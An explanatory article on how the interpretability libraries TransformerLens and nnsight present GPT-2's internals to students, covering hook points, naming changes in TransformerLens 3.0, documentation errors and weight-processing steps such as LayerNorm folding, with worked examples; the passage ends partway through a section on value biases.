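# How TransformerLens, nnsight and similar libraries shape students' mental models of transformers

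## What do interpretability libraries do with a transformer?

TransformerLens and nnsight are open-source Python libraries for looking inside neural networks, especially transformers, the family of networks behind most current large language models. Their users mostly work in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the procedure a network has learned from its trained weights. These libraries load a trained model, name the quantities it computes between input and output, and let the user record or change them while the model runs.

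Many interpretability students learn about transformers through a library such as TransformerLens or nnsight. They learn to think about the parts that have names and look at the numbers the library returns. Seemingly ordinary software design decisions, such as which values get a name or whether the weights load in their original form, therefore also affect what students believe about the model. Judging those decisions requires first understanding the model itself. The usual teaching example is still GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, and both libraries use it in their introductory code.

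### One token through GPT-2 small

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the vocabulary is fixed, with 50,257 entries in GPT-2. One complete run from input tokens to output probabilities is called a forward pass.

The introductory code of nnsight uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". GPT-2 splits it into ten tokens, including three for "Eiffel", which has no entry of its own in the vocabulary. This section follows the last token, " of".

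The model first looks up the token and its position in two tables. A table called the embedding has one row of 768 numbers for each vocabulary token, and a second table has one for each of 1,024 possible positions. The model adds the row for " of" to the row for the tenth position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream at that position, the vector to which every attention layer and every MLP adds its output. The vector's length, 768, is the width of the model.

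The vector then passes through twelve layers, also called blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP. If `x` is the residual stream entering a block, the block computes

`x_mid = x + Attention(LayerNorm(x))`

`x_next = x_mid + MLP(LayerNorm(x_mid))`

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's 768 entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation (with a tiny constant under the root to prevent division by zero), multiplies each entry by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. The attention layer or MLP receives this normalised copy, while `x` itself continues unscaled. GPT-2 small has 25 LayerNorms, two in each block and one at the end. Many later models instead use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the entries without subtracting the mean.

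Attention is the only step that moves information from one token position to another. Each attention layer in GPT-2 small has twelve heads, each working with vectors of 64 numbers. For every position, a head multiplies the normalised vector by three learned matrices (adding a bias each time) to get a query, a key and a value. For " of", the head takes the dot product of its query with the key at its own position and at each of the nine earlier ones, and divides each result by 8, the square root of 64. A mask blocks later positions. The head then applies a softmax to the ten scores, exponentiating each and dividing by the total, to get ten positive weights that sum to one. The table of such weights for all positions is the head's attention pattern. The head uses the weights for " of" to average the ten value vectors, and a fourth matrix turns the resulting 64 numbers back into 768. The model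 adds the results of all twelve heads and a bias to the residual stream.

Attention weights are easy to overinterpret. If a head puts 0.6 on " Tower", six tenths of its average comes from the value vector at that position, but you can't tell from the weight what that vector contains. By a middle layer, it may have little to do with the word "Tower", since several blocks have already added their output to the residual stream there.

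The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. One matrix expands the normalised vector from 768 numbers to 3,072. A nonlinear function called GELU then pushes most negative numbers close to zero and leaves large positive ones nearly unchanged. Another matrix brings the result back to 768 numbers, and the model adds this output to the stream too.

After the twelfth block, GPT-2 applies a final LayerNorm and then the unembedding, a matrix that turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 vocabulary tokens. The unembedding uses the same numbers as the embedding. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For this prompt, " Paris" gets the highest probability, according to an example in the nnsight documentation that applies the final LayerNorm and the unembedding to the output of the last block. The example is captioned as decoding a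 middle layer, but its code selects the last block, so the result is GPT-2's ordinary prediction.

All ten positions go through these steps in parallel, and each yields a prediction of the token after it. Because blocks only add to the residual stream, its final value at " of" is a sum of 26 vectors: the two table rows, twelve attention outputs and twelve MLP outputs. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in their survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe the stream as an "information highway" and as a shared memory in which different modules can independently store and retrieve information. The modules do add to a shared stream, but they are less independent than this description suggests, since two components may add vectors that overlap or cancel, and the sum doesn't show which component supplied what.

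### Why ordinary model code is awkward to study

For this short prompt, GPT-2 small computes 92,160 residual stream values at the ends of its blocks, 14,400 attention weights (a little under half are zero because of the mask) and 368,640 MLP activations. An ordinary call to the model returns the logits. PyTorch, the Python framework in which most of these models run, frees an intermediate value's memory as soon as nothing refers to it. During training it keeps the values it needs to compute gradients, but not under names a user could look up.

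The standard implementations of most openly available language models come from Transformers, a library made by the company Hugging Face. The library has options to return the residual stream between blocks and the attention patterns, but none to return the output of a single head.

The layout of the weights is another obstacle. A textbook description of GPT-2 gives each head its own query, key and value matrices. The Hugging Face code stores all 36 of an attention layer's matrices side by side in one block of 768 by 2,304 numbers, because a graphics processor handles one large multiplication faster than many small ones. To find a particular head's query matrix, a student has to know which 64 columns to extract. Some fast attention routines never form the full attention pattern, but compute it in pieces and keep only the averaged values. PyTorch lets a user attach a function, called a hook,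 to a module to capture its inputs or outputs. But the hook cannot reach a value computed partway through the module, and module names differ between model families.

All of this is acceptable in code for training and serving models, but it gets in the way of anyone who wants to study a trained model's internals. Neel Nanda gives this as his reason for writing TransformerLens. In its README, he recalls leaving the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, trying to do independent research, and becoming "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". He writes that there was good infrastructure for using and training models but very little for digging into their internals. He modelled the core features of TransformerLens on Garcon, Anthropic's in-house tool for the same job. Sawant and Krejčí also say that standard machine-learning infrastructure is usually optimised for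 training.

In TransformerLens, `run_with_cache` returns the logits from a forward pass and a cache of its activations, each stored under a name. The user can also supply functions that edit, remove or replace a value as the model runs.

### Reimplementing the model or wrapping it

An interpretability library can contain its own transformer, written for study, and copy the trained weights into it. Or it can leave the model's original code in place and build an interface around it.

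Up to version 3.0, the main class in TransformerLens was HookedTransformer, a single transformer implementation with a hook point (a named place where the user can read or change a value) at each quantity of interest. To support a model family, the developers had to express it in terms of this common implementation and convert its weights to match. An analysis written for GPT-2 would then run, with the same names, on any other supported model. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, the announcement of that version, Larson (2026) calls adding models the biggest pain point of the 1.x and 2.x releases, because each new architecture took significant effort to implement and support lagged behind the field. He also points out that any divergence from the Hugging Face version was a possible source of bugs. This matters more to a student than the delay, because a student using HookedTransformer is studying a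 converted copy, and errors in the conversion can mislead them about the original model.

nnsight wraps. The user opens a block of Python with `model.trace(...)` and writes the intended readings and edits inside it, and nnsight runs them at the matching points of the original model's forward pass. The names are those of the original code. GPT-2's blocks are therefore at `model.transformer.h`, and those of Llama 3.1, a model family from Meta, at `model.model.layers`. Any PyTorch network will do, including one that the user has just put together from two linear layers.

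TransformerBridge, the class introduced in TransformerLens 3.0, also runs the original Hugging Face model but keeps uniform names across architectures. For each architecture, a developer writes an adapter that maps the original model's modules onto a small set of general components: embedding, attention, MLP, normalisation and blocks. The vector entering the first block is named `blocks.0.hook_in` in both GPT-2 and Llama.

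TransformerLens uses the same names across models, so a student who meets `blocks.0` in every model learns early, and correctly, that most language models share a basic structure, but may be slow to notice where they differ. With nnsight, which keeps each model's native names, the student usually has to print the model to find out what its parts are called. This is tedious, but the printout shows what that particular model consists of.

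Tutorials written a few years apart can disagree because the two projects have changed over time. Nanda's library first appeared in 2022 as EasyTransformer, a name still found in an early tutorial, TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*. The release list in piwheels' *transformer-lens* dates version 0.2.0 to 25 December 2022, 1.0.0 to 16 January 2023 and 2.0.0 to 30 May 2024. With 2.0 the project adopted semantic versioning, which reserves changes that break existing code for new major versions. The TransformerLens announcement of that release therefore postponed the removal of two outdated features until 3.0.

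Version 3.0 followed on 17 April 2026, two months after Jonah Larson took over as primary maintainer. By Larson's count, the library supported roughly two dozen model families at version 2.0, and the bridge started with 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. The project has deprecated HookedTransformer, but it still works throughout the 3.x series. According to a notice in TransformerLens' *Model Tables*, the next major version will remove it, but Larson describes the removal as an intention that the project has not yet made official.

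Development of TransformerLens has continued since. A third-party package index, depscope's *transformer-lens*, lists a version 3.1.0. The README in a mirror of the code repository, GitCode's *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, now lists more than 15,000 models in over 140 architecture families. nnsight was published a little later. Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues described it in a 2024 paper together with NDIF, which runs the same traces remotely on models too large for the user's machine. nnsight had reached version 0.8.4 by November 2026.

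In TransformerLens 3.x, code copied from a 2023 tutorial still loads a HookedTransformer, which by default modifies the weights on loading, as it did in 2023. If a student follows the current advice and changes only the loading call, to TransformerBridge, the rest of the code may run without errors but give different numbers from the tutorial's, because TransformerBridge leaves the weights unchanged unless the user requests the old processing. A description of what TransformerLens does therefore needs to specify the version and, since 3.0, the class.

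### What counts as a good mental model

A mental model is the picture of how a system works that a person uses to predict what it will do. The TransformerLens guide to migrating from version 2 to version 3 uses the phrase more narrowly, for a picture of the library. According to the guide, the loading call has changed, "but the mental model is the same": the user supplies the name of a model and gets back an object with the familiar functions. A student's picture of the library can remain accurate after the move to 3.0 even if their picture of the transformer turns out to be wrong, or was wrong all along without any case exposing it.

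One test of a library's convention is whether it helps a student predict what the model does when the input, the intervention or the architecture changes. A student can know the vocabulary and still be unable to make these predictions. A convention can pass the test even if it differs from how the model is stored. For example, Hugging Face weight files don't store separate matrices for each head, but a student who thinks in terms of separate heads will still predict the computation correctly because the arithmetic gives the same result.

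The introductory code for nnsight includes a good test case for this. Inside the trace, the first instruction sets the output of GPT-2's first block to zero at all ten positions, and the rest of the model then runs. The comment describes this as editing "a layer's output". How should this edit affect the prediction of " Paris"?

The output of a block in this code is `x_next`, the entire residual stream, including the two table rows that went in at the start. Setting it to zero therefore deletes all information about the prompt and leaves the same vector at all ten positions. The next LayerNorm turns each of these vectors into its learned bias. Every head then averages identical value vectors, and since the attention weights sum to one, the average is that same vector whatever the attention pattern. The MLP applies the same function at each position, so the positions stay identical up to the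 last layer, and the edited model gives one fixed set of probabilities at every position and for every prompt. A student who takes a layer's output to be the layer's contribution will instead expect the model to do somewhat worse, because it has lost one twelfth of its layers.

In Llama 3.1, the attention layers, MLPs and unembedding have no biases, and the normalisation is RMSNorm, which has a learned scale but no bias. Under the same edit, the first normalisation receives a vector of zeros and outputs zeros. Every later block adds zero, so all the logits are zero and the model assigns the same probability to each token in its vocabulary. GPT-2 under this edit still assigns different probabilities to different tokens, entirely because of its biases. A student can work this out from the two equations for a block and the definitions of the two normalisation steps, without running either model.

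A student could remove only the first block's contribution by setting the outputs of its attention layer and MLP to zero, without editing the residual stream directly. Whether the student thinks of this depends partly on what the library calls these values. In nnsight, the name `output` matches the code but doesn't indicate that the value is a running total. The older TransformerLens name for the vector entering a block, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`, refers to the residual stream, but the preferred name in version 3.0, `blocks.0.hook_in`, does not.

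## What does a hook point show a student?

A hook point is a piece of the model that does nothing until the user attaches a function to it. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* defines it as PyTorch's `nn.Identity`, a module that returns its input unchanged, placed at a named position in the model. In an ordinary run, the first block's queries pass through the hook point `blocks.0.attn.hook_q` unchanged. If the user has attached a function there, PyTorch calls it on the queries. The function can copy them, edit them or return a replacement of the same shape, and the model continues with the result.

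Hook points use ordinary PyTorch hooks, which can only reach what enters or leaves a module. HookedTransformer works around that limit by giving each value of interest its own do-nothing module, even in the middle of an attention layer. (nnsight instead reaches values through the original code's module names.) Each hook point also has a fixed text name, so the same string identifies the same kind of value in every block.

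### Reading and editing a value

To read values, a student usually calls `run_with_cache` and then looks them up by hook name in the activation cache:

```python
prompt = "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(prompt, prepend_bos=False)
cache["blocks.0.hook_resid_post"]
```

The cache is a record of one run on one prompt. Changing a number in it afterwards has no effect on the model.

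Without `prepend_bos=False`, both HookedTransformer and TransformerBridge by default put a beginning-of-sequence token in front of any text, so the ten-token Eiffel Tower prompt would fill eleven positions. TransformerLens' documentation for the older class, *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, explains that attention heads often use the first position as a resting place and lose information about the token there. It recommends the extra token even for GPT-2, which OpenAI trained without one. A student who counts tokens by hand and forgets the default will read every value one token too early.

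Editing works through `run_with_hooks`, which takes pairs of a hook name and a function. This code removes one head's contribution:

```python
def remove_head(z, hook):
    z[:, :, 8, :] = 0
    return z

model.run_with_hooks(
    prompt, prepend_bos=False,
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.0.attn.hook_z", remove_head)])
```

The library numbers blocks and heads from zero, so head 8 in block 0 is the ninth head of the first block. TransformerLens's older demo notebook ablates the same head by zeroing its value vectors, although the accompanying text refers to head 7. The ablation raises the model's average loss on a 33-token sentence about language processing from 3.999 to 4.117, so the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls by about 11 percent. A test on a single sentence can't show what the head does.

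Two details of hooks can spoil an experiment without producing an error. A hook function that returns nothing normally leaves the value unchanged, but if it edits the tensor in place, as `remove_head` does, the edit takes effect even without a `return` line. Functions that a student attaches with `add_hook`, rather than through `run_with_hooks`, stay attached, so a forgotten ablation affects every later run in the notebook, including runs where the student believes the model is intact.

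The demo's longer example is activation patching, in which the user copies a value from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Both prompts begin with John and Mary going to a store. The clean prompt ends "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", and in the corrupted one John gives the milk. The example measures the logit of " John" minus that of " Mary" at the last position, which is 4.276 for the clean prompt and -2.738 for the corrupted one. The code runs the corrupted prompt once for each block and position, each time replacing the residual stream there with its clean value. It then rescales the results so that 0 matches the corrupted run and 1 matches the clean run. In early blocks, only a patch at the second subject (the "Mary" or "John" who gives the milk) restores the clean answer. In later blocks, the patch must be at the final position, because heads in layers 7 and 8 have moved the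 information there.

A student looking at the plot might mistakenly say layers 8 and 9. The experiment patches `hook_resid_pre`, the residual stream as it enters a block, so layer 8's output first appears in the row for layer 9. The student can avoid this mistake from the hook's name alone if they read "pre" as "before this block has added anything".

### The main hooks in one block

The table lists the main hook points in GPT-2 small's first block, for the ten-token prompt without the extra token. Every name starts with `blocks.0.`, and the shapes omit the first dimension, which is the number of prompts.

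| HookedTransformer name | Name in TransformerBridge 3.x | Shape | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `hook_resid_pre` | `hook_in` | 10 × 768 | Residual stream entering the block |
| `ln1.hook_scale` | see below | 10 × 1 | The number LayerNorm divides each vector by |
| `ln1.hook_normalized` | see below | 10 × 768 | Normalised copy that attention reads |
| `attn.hook_q`, `attn.hook_k`, `attn.hook_v` | `attn.q.hook_out` and so on | 10 × 12 × 64 each | Each head's queries, keys and values |
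| `attn.hook_attn_scores` | same | 12 × 10 × 10 | Scores before the softmax |
| `attn.hook_pattern` | same | 12 × 10 × 10 | Attention weights after the softmax |
| `attn.hook_z` | `attn.o.hook_in` | 10 × 12 × 64 | Each head's weighted average of values |
| `attn.hook_result` (optional) | see below | 10 × 12 × 768 | Each head's own addition to the stream |
| `hook_attn_out` | `attn.hook_out` | 10 × 768 | The whole attention layer's addition |
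| `hook_resid_mid` | `ln2.hook_in` | 10 × 768 | Residual stream between attention and MLP |
| `mlp.hook_pre` | same | 10 × 3,072 | MLP values before GELU (`mlp.hook_post` has them after) |
| `hook_mlp_out` | `mlp.hook_out` | 10 × 768 | The MLP's addition |
| `hook_resid_post` | `hook_out` | 10 × 768 | Residual stream leaving the block |

The head dimension comes after the token position in `hook_z` but before both token positions in `hook_pattern`. If a student removes the prompt dimension, `[3]` selects the fourth token from `hook_z` but the fourth head from `hook_pattern`, and neither causes an error. According to a comment in the cache's source code, reproduced in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py*, keeping track of dimensions is the biggest source of bugs in that file.

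### Distinctions the names make clear

The older names separate the running total from what each layer adds to it. The three `resid` values are totals, and the two ending in `attn_out` and `mlp_out` are contributions:

`hook_resid_mid = hook_resid_pre + hook_attn_out`

`hook_resid_post = hook_resid_mid + hook_mlp_out`

A student can confirm both equations from the cache, up to rounding. The nnsight example zeroed what TransformerLens calls `hook_resid_post`. To remove only the block's contribution, a student would zero `hook_attn_out` and `hook_mlp_out` instead.

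In some models the middle value doesn't exist. GPT-J and Pythia, for example, give attention and the MLP the same input and add both outputs at once. *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.block module* says that both of TransformerLens' model classes leave out `hook_resid_mid` for such blocks. A student who looks for that hook and can't find it learns that these blocks have no middle value.

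The difference between scores and pattern matters most when a student wants to stop a head from attending to a token. Suppose a head at " of" gives " Tower" a weight of 0.6. Setting that entry of `hook_pattern` to zero leaves the other weights as they were, so they now sum to 0.4 and the head's average shrinks. If the student instead sets the score to minus infinity, the softmax runs afterwards and multiplies every other weight by 2.5, so they sum to one again. Either edit could be described as "removing attention to Tower", but only the second makes the head attend more to the other tokens. Both edits require the model to compute the full pattern, which some fast attention routines never do.

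One head's output has two hooks. `hook_z` has the 64 numbers per position that the head produces by averaging across positions, and `hook_result` has the 768 numbers per position that it adds to the residual stream after its output matrix. Storing the results of all twelve heads separately takes twelve times as many numbers as storing the attention layer's summed output, or 92,160 instead of 7,680 for ten tokens. Across all twelve blocks and a full context of 1,024 tokens, the separate results take about 453 megabytes in 32-bit numbers, compared with 38 for the summed outputs.

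That is why `hook_result` is off by default and the user has to call `set_use_attn_result(True)` to turn it on. The documentation of both classes warns that it "can easily burn through GPU memory". Leaving it off loses no information, since multiplying one head's part of `hook_z` by that head's output matrix gives the same 768 numbers, and `hook_z` is no larger than the summed output.

The model usually doesn't compute each head's result separately, because one large matrix multiplication produces their sum directly. Other optional hooks are even more artificial. In an ordinary run, all twelve heads read the same normalised vector. `set_use_attn_in(True)` gives each head its own copy of the residual stream, so a researcher can change what one head reads without affecting the others. `set_use_split_qkv_input(True)` makes separate copies for queries, keys and values. These copies help researchers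 trace which earlier output affects which head, but a student should not conclude that GPT-2 contains twelve residual streams.

### What a list of names leaves out

The demo notebook says that "every activation inside the transformer is surrounded by a hook point". The HookedTransformer documentation says this only of "every interesting activation", which is more accurate because the developers had to choose which activations to hook. A student who believes the demo may mistake the list of hook points for a complete list of the model's parts.

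The contribution of " Tower" to one head's output at " of" is the attention weight multiplied by the value vector at " Tower" and then by the head's output matrix. This is a natural quantity to ask about, and a student can compute it from two cached values and a weight matrix, but the table has no name for it.

Many researchers look for units smaller than the whole value at a hook point. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates each residual vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing such directions, lists 24,576 of them from Joseph Bloom's autoencoder for the single hook point `blocks.2.hook_resid_pre` in GPT-2 small. Two OpenAI models generated descriptions of direction 4312, and both descriptions refer to mentions of the city of Hull. A search restricted to whole hook values would not have identified this direction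 as a candidate, but separate evidence is needed to show whether GPT-2 itself computes with it.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a named value is a meaningful unit. A student can use `hook_q` to read the 64 numbers in a GPT-2 head's query, but the HookedTransformer documentation calls queries, keys and values "somewhat arbitrary intermediate terms". If someone changed the head's weights and biases so that its queries and keys were rotated in the same way, all 64 numbers in each query could change while the dot products, and therefore the model's predictions, stayed the same. A single entry of a query may therefore have no meaning of its own. An attention layer's output also has a name, but it is the sum of the outputs of twelve heads that may be doing unrelated things.

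Reading a value also doesn't show that the model uses it. Suppose a student examines `blocks.11.hook_resid_post`, the output of the last block in GPT-2 small, at " Tower" and finds that a simple classifier can recover "Paris" from the vector. No attention layer follows, so the vector can't affect the prediction at " of", which is the one the student wants to explain. It affects only the model's prediction of the token after " Tower".

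In earlier blocks, the value can affect the prediction, but the student has to intervene to find out whether it does. A large effect shows that the prediction depends on the value in that experiment, but a small effect is harder to interpret. *The Hydra Effect*, a study of ablation in language models, describes "self-repair", in which later computation partly makes up for what an ablation removed. A head can therefore contribute to a prediction in the normal run even if the prediction stays the same when the head is removed.

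### The change to `hook_in` and `hook_out`

TransformerBridge uses a simpler naming rule, giving each component a `hook_in` and a `hook_out`. A student who knows the components can often guess a name without looking it up, and the rule works for parts that GPT-2 doesn't have. But the suffix no longer separates totals from contributions. `blocks.0.hook_out` is the whole residual stream, because a block includes its own additions to the stream. `blocks.0.attn.hook_out` and `blocks.0.mlp.hook_out` are only contributions, because GPT-2 adds them to the stream outside those modules. All three have the same shape, so mixing them up doesn't raise an error.

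The project's own documentation contains this mistake. The May 2026 version of TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `attn.hook_out` as the equivalent of both `hook_attn_out` and `hook_resid_mid`, and describes the latter as the residual stream after attention. These are different values, because the residual stream after attention also includes everything that was in the stream before it. The alias table in the code documentation of 9 May 2026 maps `hook_attn_out` to `attn.hook_out` and `hook_resid_mid` to `ln2.hook_in`, the vector entering the second LayerNorm. A later copy from June, in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package*, has the same two entries. So the error is in the page, and the software reads the right values. Someone who follows the page and replaces the old name `hook_resid_mid` with `attn.hook_out` will get only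 the attention layer's contribution instead of the full residual stream.

The effect of editing at `ln2.hook_in` is less certain than the result of reading there. GPT-2 normalises one copy of the middle value for the MLP and adds the MLP's output to the other. In HookedTransformer, an edit at `hook_resid_mid` reaches both copies. An edit at the LayerNorm's input would reach only the MLP's copy unless the bridge also redirects the other. According to its class description, the bridge patches Hugging Face blocks to place hooks where HookedTransformer had them, but the alias table doesn't show whether the patch redirects the second copy. A student can test this by replacing `hook_resid_mid` at every position with the values from another prompt of equal length. If the edit reaches both copies, the logits will match the other prompt's.

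The same page maps `hook_normalized` and `hook_scale` to `ln1.hook_out` and gives all of them the shape of a full residual vector. The source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/layer_norm.py* (2026) shows that they are separate hook points in HookedTransformer, where the scale is a single divisor per position. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.normalization module* documents the bridge's class for normalisation layers, which lists aliases for the learned weight and bias but none that would join these two hooks. This again points to an error in the page, though the class listing alone doesn't prove that the bridge returns the right scale. If the cached `hook_scale` has 768 numbers per token, it isn't the divisor.

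For `hook_result`, the page lists the alias `attn.hook_hidden_states` and a shape with no head dimension. A tensor of that shape would hold the sum of the twelve heads' outputs instead of each output separately. The bridge still has the `set_use_attn_result` switch to expose each head's result, so here too a student should check for a dimension of 12 before treating the numbers as per-head outputs.

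One old name did change meaning in the software. In HookedTransformer, `hook_mlp_in` is the residual stream before the second LayerNorm. The bridge's alias table of 9 May 2026 pointed it to `mlp.hook_in`, which in GPT-2 comes after that LayerNorm. By June the alias was gone, and TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* described `hook_mlp_in` as an optional hook on the stream before normalisation, as in HookedTransformer. A notebook using this name on the bridge could therefore have run in both months and returned vectors of the same shape but different values.

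TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.hook_registration module* documents a test that can catch such differences. It compares the bridge's values at commonly used hooks with those of a HookedTransformer, with a default tolerance of 0.02. The test needs a HookedTransformer version of the model, which many of the architectures that the bridge added don't have.

In some of these newer models, even the standard translation of `hook_resid_pre` to `hook_in` fails. Blocks with a design called AltUp carry several residual vectors for each token. `hook_in` returns all of them, while `hook_resid_pre` returns only the active one, so the older name behaves as a GPT-2 user would expect.

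Students can avoid much of the translation by keeping the old names, but the documentation is inconsistent about how. The TransformerLens migration guide presents `hook_resid_pre` and `hook_in` as interchangeable on any bridge, while the hook documentation lists the old names only under compatibility mode. A cautious student will call `enable_compatibility_mode()`, but by default this also rewrites the model's weights. Afterwards, `blocks.0.hook_out` can contain different numbers for the same prompt, even though the predicted probabilities are the same up to rounding. Passing `no_processing=True` keeps the old names and leaves the weights unchanged.

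## How can a library rewrite a model's weights without changing its predictions?

A trained model's weights are one of many sets of numbers that compute the same function. If one layer doubles a value and the next triples it, a single multiplication by 6 gives the same result. Weight processing uses this redundancy to put a model into an equivalent form that is easier to analyse.

In both the 2.x and 3.x releases, HookedTransformer applies four such steps by default when it loads a model. TransformerBridge applies them only in compatibility mode. Larson names three of the four in the 3.0 announcement: folding LayerNorm, centering the weights that write to the residual stream, and centering the unembedding. The fourth moves the value biases. Another step, which rewrites the matrices inside each attention head, is off by default.

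Apart from rounding error, the default steps don't change any of GPT-2's output probabilities when the model runs without edits. They may still affect cached values and the results of interventions.

### Folding LayerNorm into the next layer

LayerNorm consists of four operations, here applied to a residual vector `x`:

`centered = x - mean(x)`

`normalised = centered / size(centered)`

`scaled = normalised * w`

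`output = scaled + b`

The size is the root mean square of the centered entries, and `w` and `b` are the learned scale and bias. In GPT-2, the next operation is always a linear map, which multiplies the output by a matrix `W` and may add a bias `c`. The two stages together compute

`(normalised * w + b) W + c = normalised W_folded + c_folded`

where `W_folded` is `W` with row `i` multiplied by `w[i]`, and `c_folded` is `b W + c`. Scaling an entry and then multiplying it by a row of weights gives the same result as multiplying the entry by a row that already includes the scale. The library stores the folded matrix and bias and discards `w` and `b`.

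A model of width 4 is small enough to check by hand. In this example, `x` is `(1, 2, 3, 6)`, the scale is `(2, 1, 1, 0.5)` and the bias is `(0, 1, 0, 0)`. One column of the next matrix is `(1, -1, 0, 4)`, with no added bias. The mean of `x` is 3, so the centered vector is `(-2, -1, 0, 3)`. The mean of its squares is 3.5, so its root mean square is 1.871.

In the original model, dividing by the size gives `(-1.069, -0.535, 0, 1.604)`. The scale turns this into `(-2.138, -0.535, 0, 0.802)`, and the bias raises the second entry to 0.465. The dot product with the column is -2.138 - 0.465 + 3.207 = 0.604.

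In the folded model, the column is `(2, -1, 0, 2)` and the bias is the dot product of `(0, 1, 0, 0)` with the original column, which is -1. The centered vector times the folded column is -4 + 1 + 0 + 6 = 3. Dividing by the size and adding the bias gives 3/1.871 - 1 = 0.604.

The folded calculation divides after multiplying by the column, which works because the size is a single number for the whole vector. *FlashNorm* (2024) uses the same algebra outside interpretability, to make models run faster. It merges RMSNorm's scale into the next linear layer and postpones the division, and it shows that the three versions of the calculation are mathematically identical.

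Folding makes another simplification possible. The normalised vector's entries sum to zero, so adding the same number to every entry of a folded column can't change their dot product. HookedTransformer therefore subtracts each folded column's mean. Here the mean is 0.75, and the column becomes `(1.25, -1.75, -0.75, 1.25)`. Its product with the centered vector is -2.5 + 1.75 + 0 + 3.75, which is still 3.

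The code has to fold the biases first, according to a comment in the 2.x source reproduced in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/*. In this example, computing the bias from the finished column would give -1.75 instead of -1, and an output of -0.146.

In GPT-2 small, folding removes 38,400 learned numbers, the scales and biases of all 25 LayerNorms. The LayerNorm before an attention layer feeds the query, key and value matrices of twelve heads, so the library writes the same scale into 36 matrices. The final LayerNorm feeds the unembedding, which has no bias in OpenAI's GPT-2. Folding gives it one, with an entry for each of the 50,257 vocabulary tokens. The unembedding bias that a student finds in a HookedTransformer is therefore the last LayerNorm's bias in another form. GPT-Neo, a similar model from the research group EleutherAI, has no query, key or value biases. According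 to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, version 3.x creates zero-filled ones to hold the folded LayerNorm biases.

GPT-2 uses one table as both the embedding and the unembedding. If the library wrote the final LayerNorm's scale into the shared table, it would also rescale the vectors that enter the first block, and the predictions would change. HookedTransformer keeps two separate matrices, `W_E` and `W_U`, and folds the scale only into `W_U`.

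### Centering what the layers write

The vectors `(1, 2, 3, 6)` and `(11, 12, 13, 16)` have the same centered version, so LayerNorm gives the same output for both. In GPT-2, every attention layer, every MLP and the unembedding read the residual stream through a LayerNorm. Adding the same number to all 768 entries of the residual stream therefore doesn't change their outputs.

Such a change moves the vector along the direction `(1, 1, ..., 1)`. A comment in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/layer_norm_pre.py* (2026) describes centering as equivalent to deleting one direction of the residual space. GPT-2 small's residual stream therefore has 767 usable dimensions, although each vector has 768 entries.

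The library can remove this direction in advance from everything that writes to the stream. An MLP's output is `h W_out + b_out`, where `h` holds its 3,072 activations. The library subtracts the mean of each row of `W_out` from that row, and the mean of `b_out` from `b_out`. The output is a weighted sum of these rows plus the bias, all of which now have mean zero, so it also has mean zero whatever the activations are.

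The vector entering the first block differs from the original only by a constant added to every entry. The first LayerNorm removes the constant, so the attention layer computes the same attention pattern as before and writes the same output minus its mean. The next LayerNorm therefore also receives a vector that differs only by a constant. This continues through all twelve blocks to the final LayerNorm, which passes the same values to the unembedding as in the original model.

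TransformerLens' descriptions of this step differ on which weights it changes. The explanatory comment in the 2.x code lists `W_out` twice and omits the attention output matrix `W_O`. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, for 3.x, mentions only the attention and MLP outputs. The 2.x code itself also centers the token table, the position table and the output biases. Leaving one of them out wouldn't change the predictions, but the residual stream's mean would no longer be exactly zero.

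Another comment in the same code could cause a real error. It gives the dimensions of `W_O` as head, model width, head width, while the class documentation gives them as head, head width, model width. The code averages over the last dimension, which is correct only for the order in the documentation. A student who reimplemented the step from the comment would average over a head's 64 internal numbers, which would change the predictions.

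### Centering the unembedding

Subtracting a number `m` from every logit multiplies each exponential in the final softmax, and their sum, by `exp(-m)`. Softmax divides each exponential by that sum, so the factor cancels and the probabilities stay the same.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with logits `(5, 3, 1)`. Their mean is 3, and subtracting it gives `(2, 0, -2)`. Both sets of logits give probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

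The library changes the unembedding so that the logits average zero on every prompt. It subtracts the average of the 50,257 columns of `W_U` from each column, and the average of the unembedding's bias from each of its entries. The mean logit this removes may vary between positions, but the predictions stay the same because the softmax at each position uses only the logits at that position.

This step differs from the centering after folding, though both apply to `W_U`. The earlier centering subtracts the mean of the 768 entries in each token's column, while this step subtracts the mean across tokens from each of the 768 rows. The two don't interfere, because if the entries of every column sum to zero, so do those of the average column, and subtracting it leaves the sums at zero.

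According to the TransformerLens class documentation, the reason for the step is that a component can add the same amount to every logit, which a student might mistake for support for a particular token. The step doesn't change the difference between any two logits, so the gap of 4.276 between " John" and " Mary" in the activation patching example stays the same. The model's loss doesn't change either.

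Of the four default steps, only `center_unembed` alters the logits. The page on compatibility mode wrongly attributes the change to folding, warning that the processed logits will not match Hugging Face's because "folding changes weights". Folding does change weights, but the worked example shows why its outputs stay the same. A student who switches on `fold_ln` alone should get Hugging Face's logits up to rounding, while one who switches on `center_unembed` alone should see all the logits at a position shift by the same amount.

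### Moving the value biases

An attention head adds the same bias `b_V` to the value vector at every position before averaging them with attention weights `a_j` that sum to one:

`sum_j a_j (v_j + b_V) = sum_j a_j v_j + b_V`

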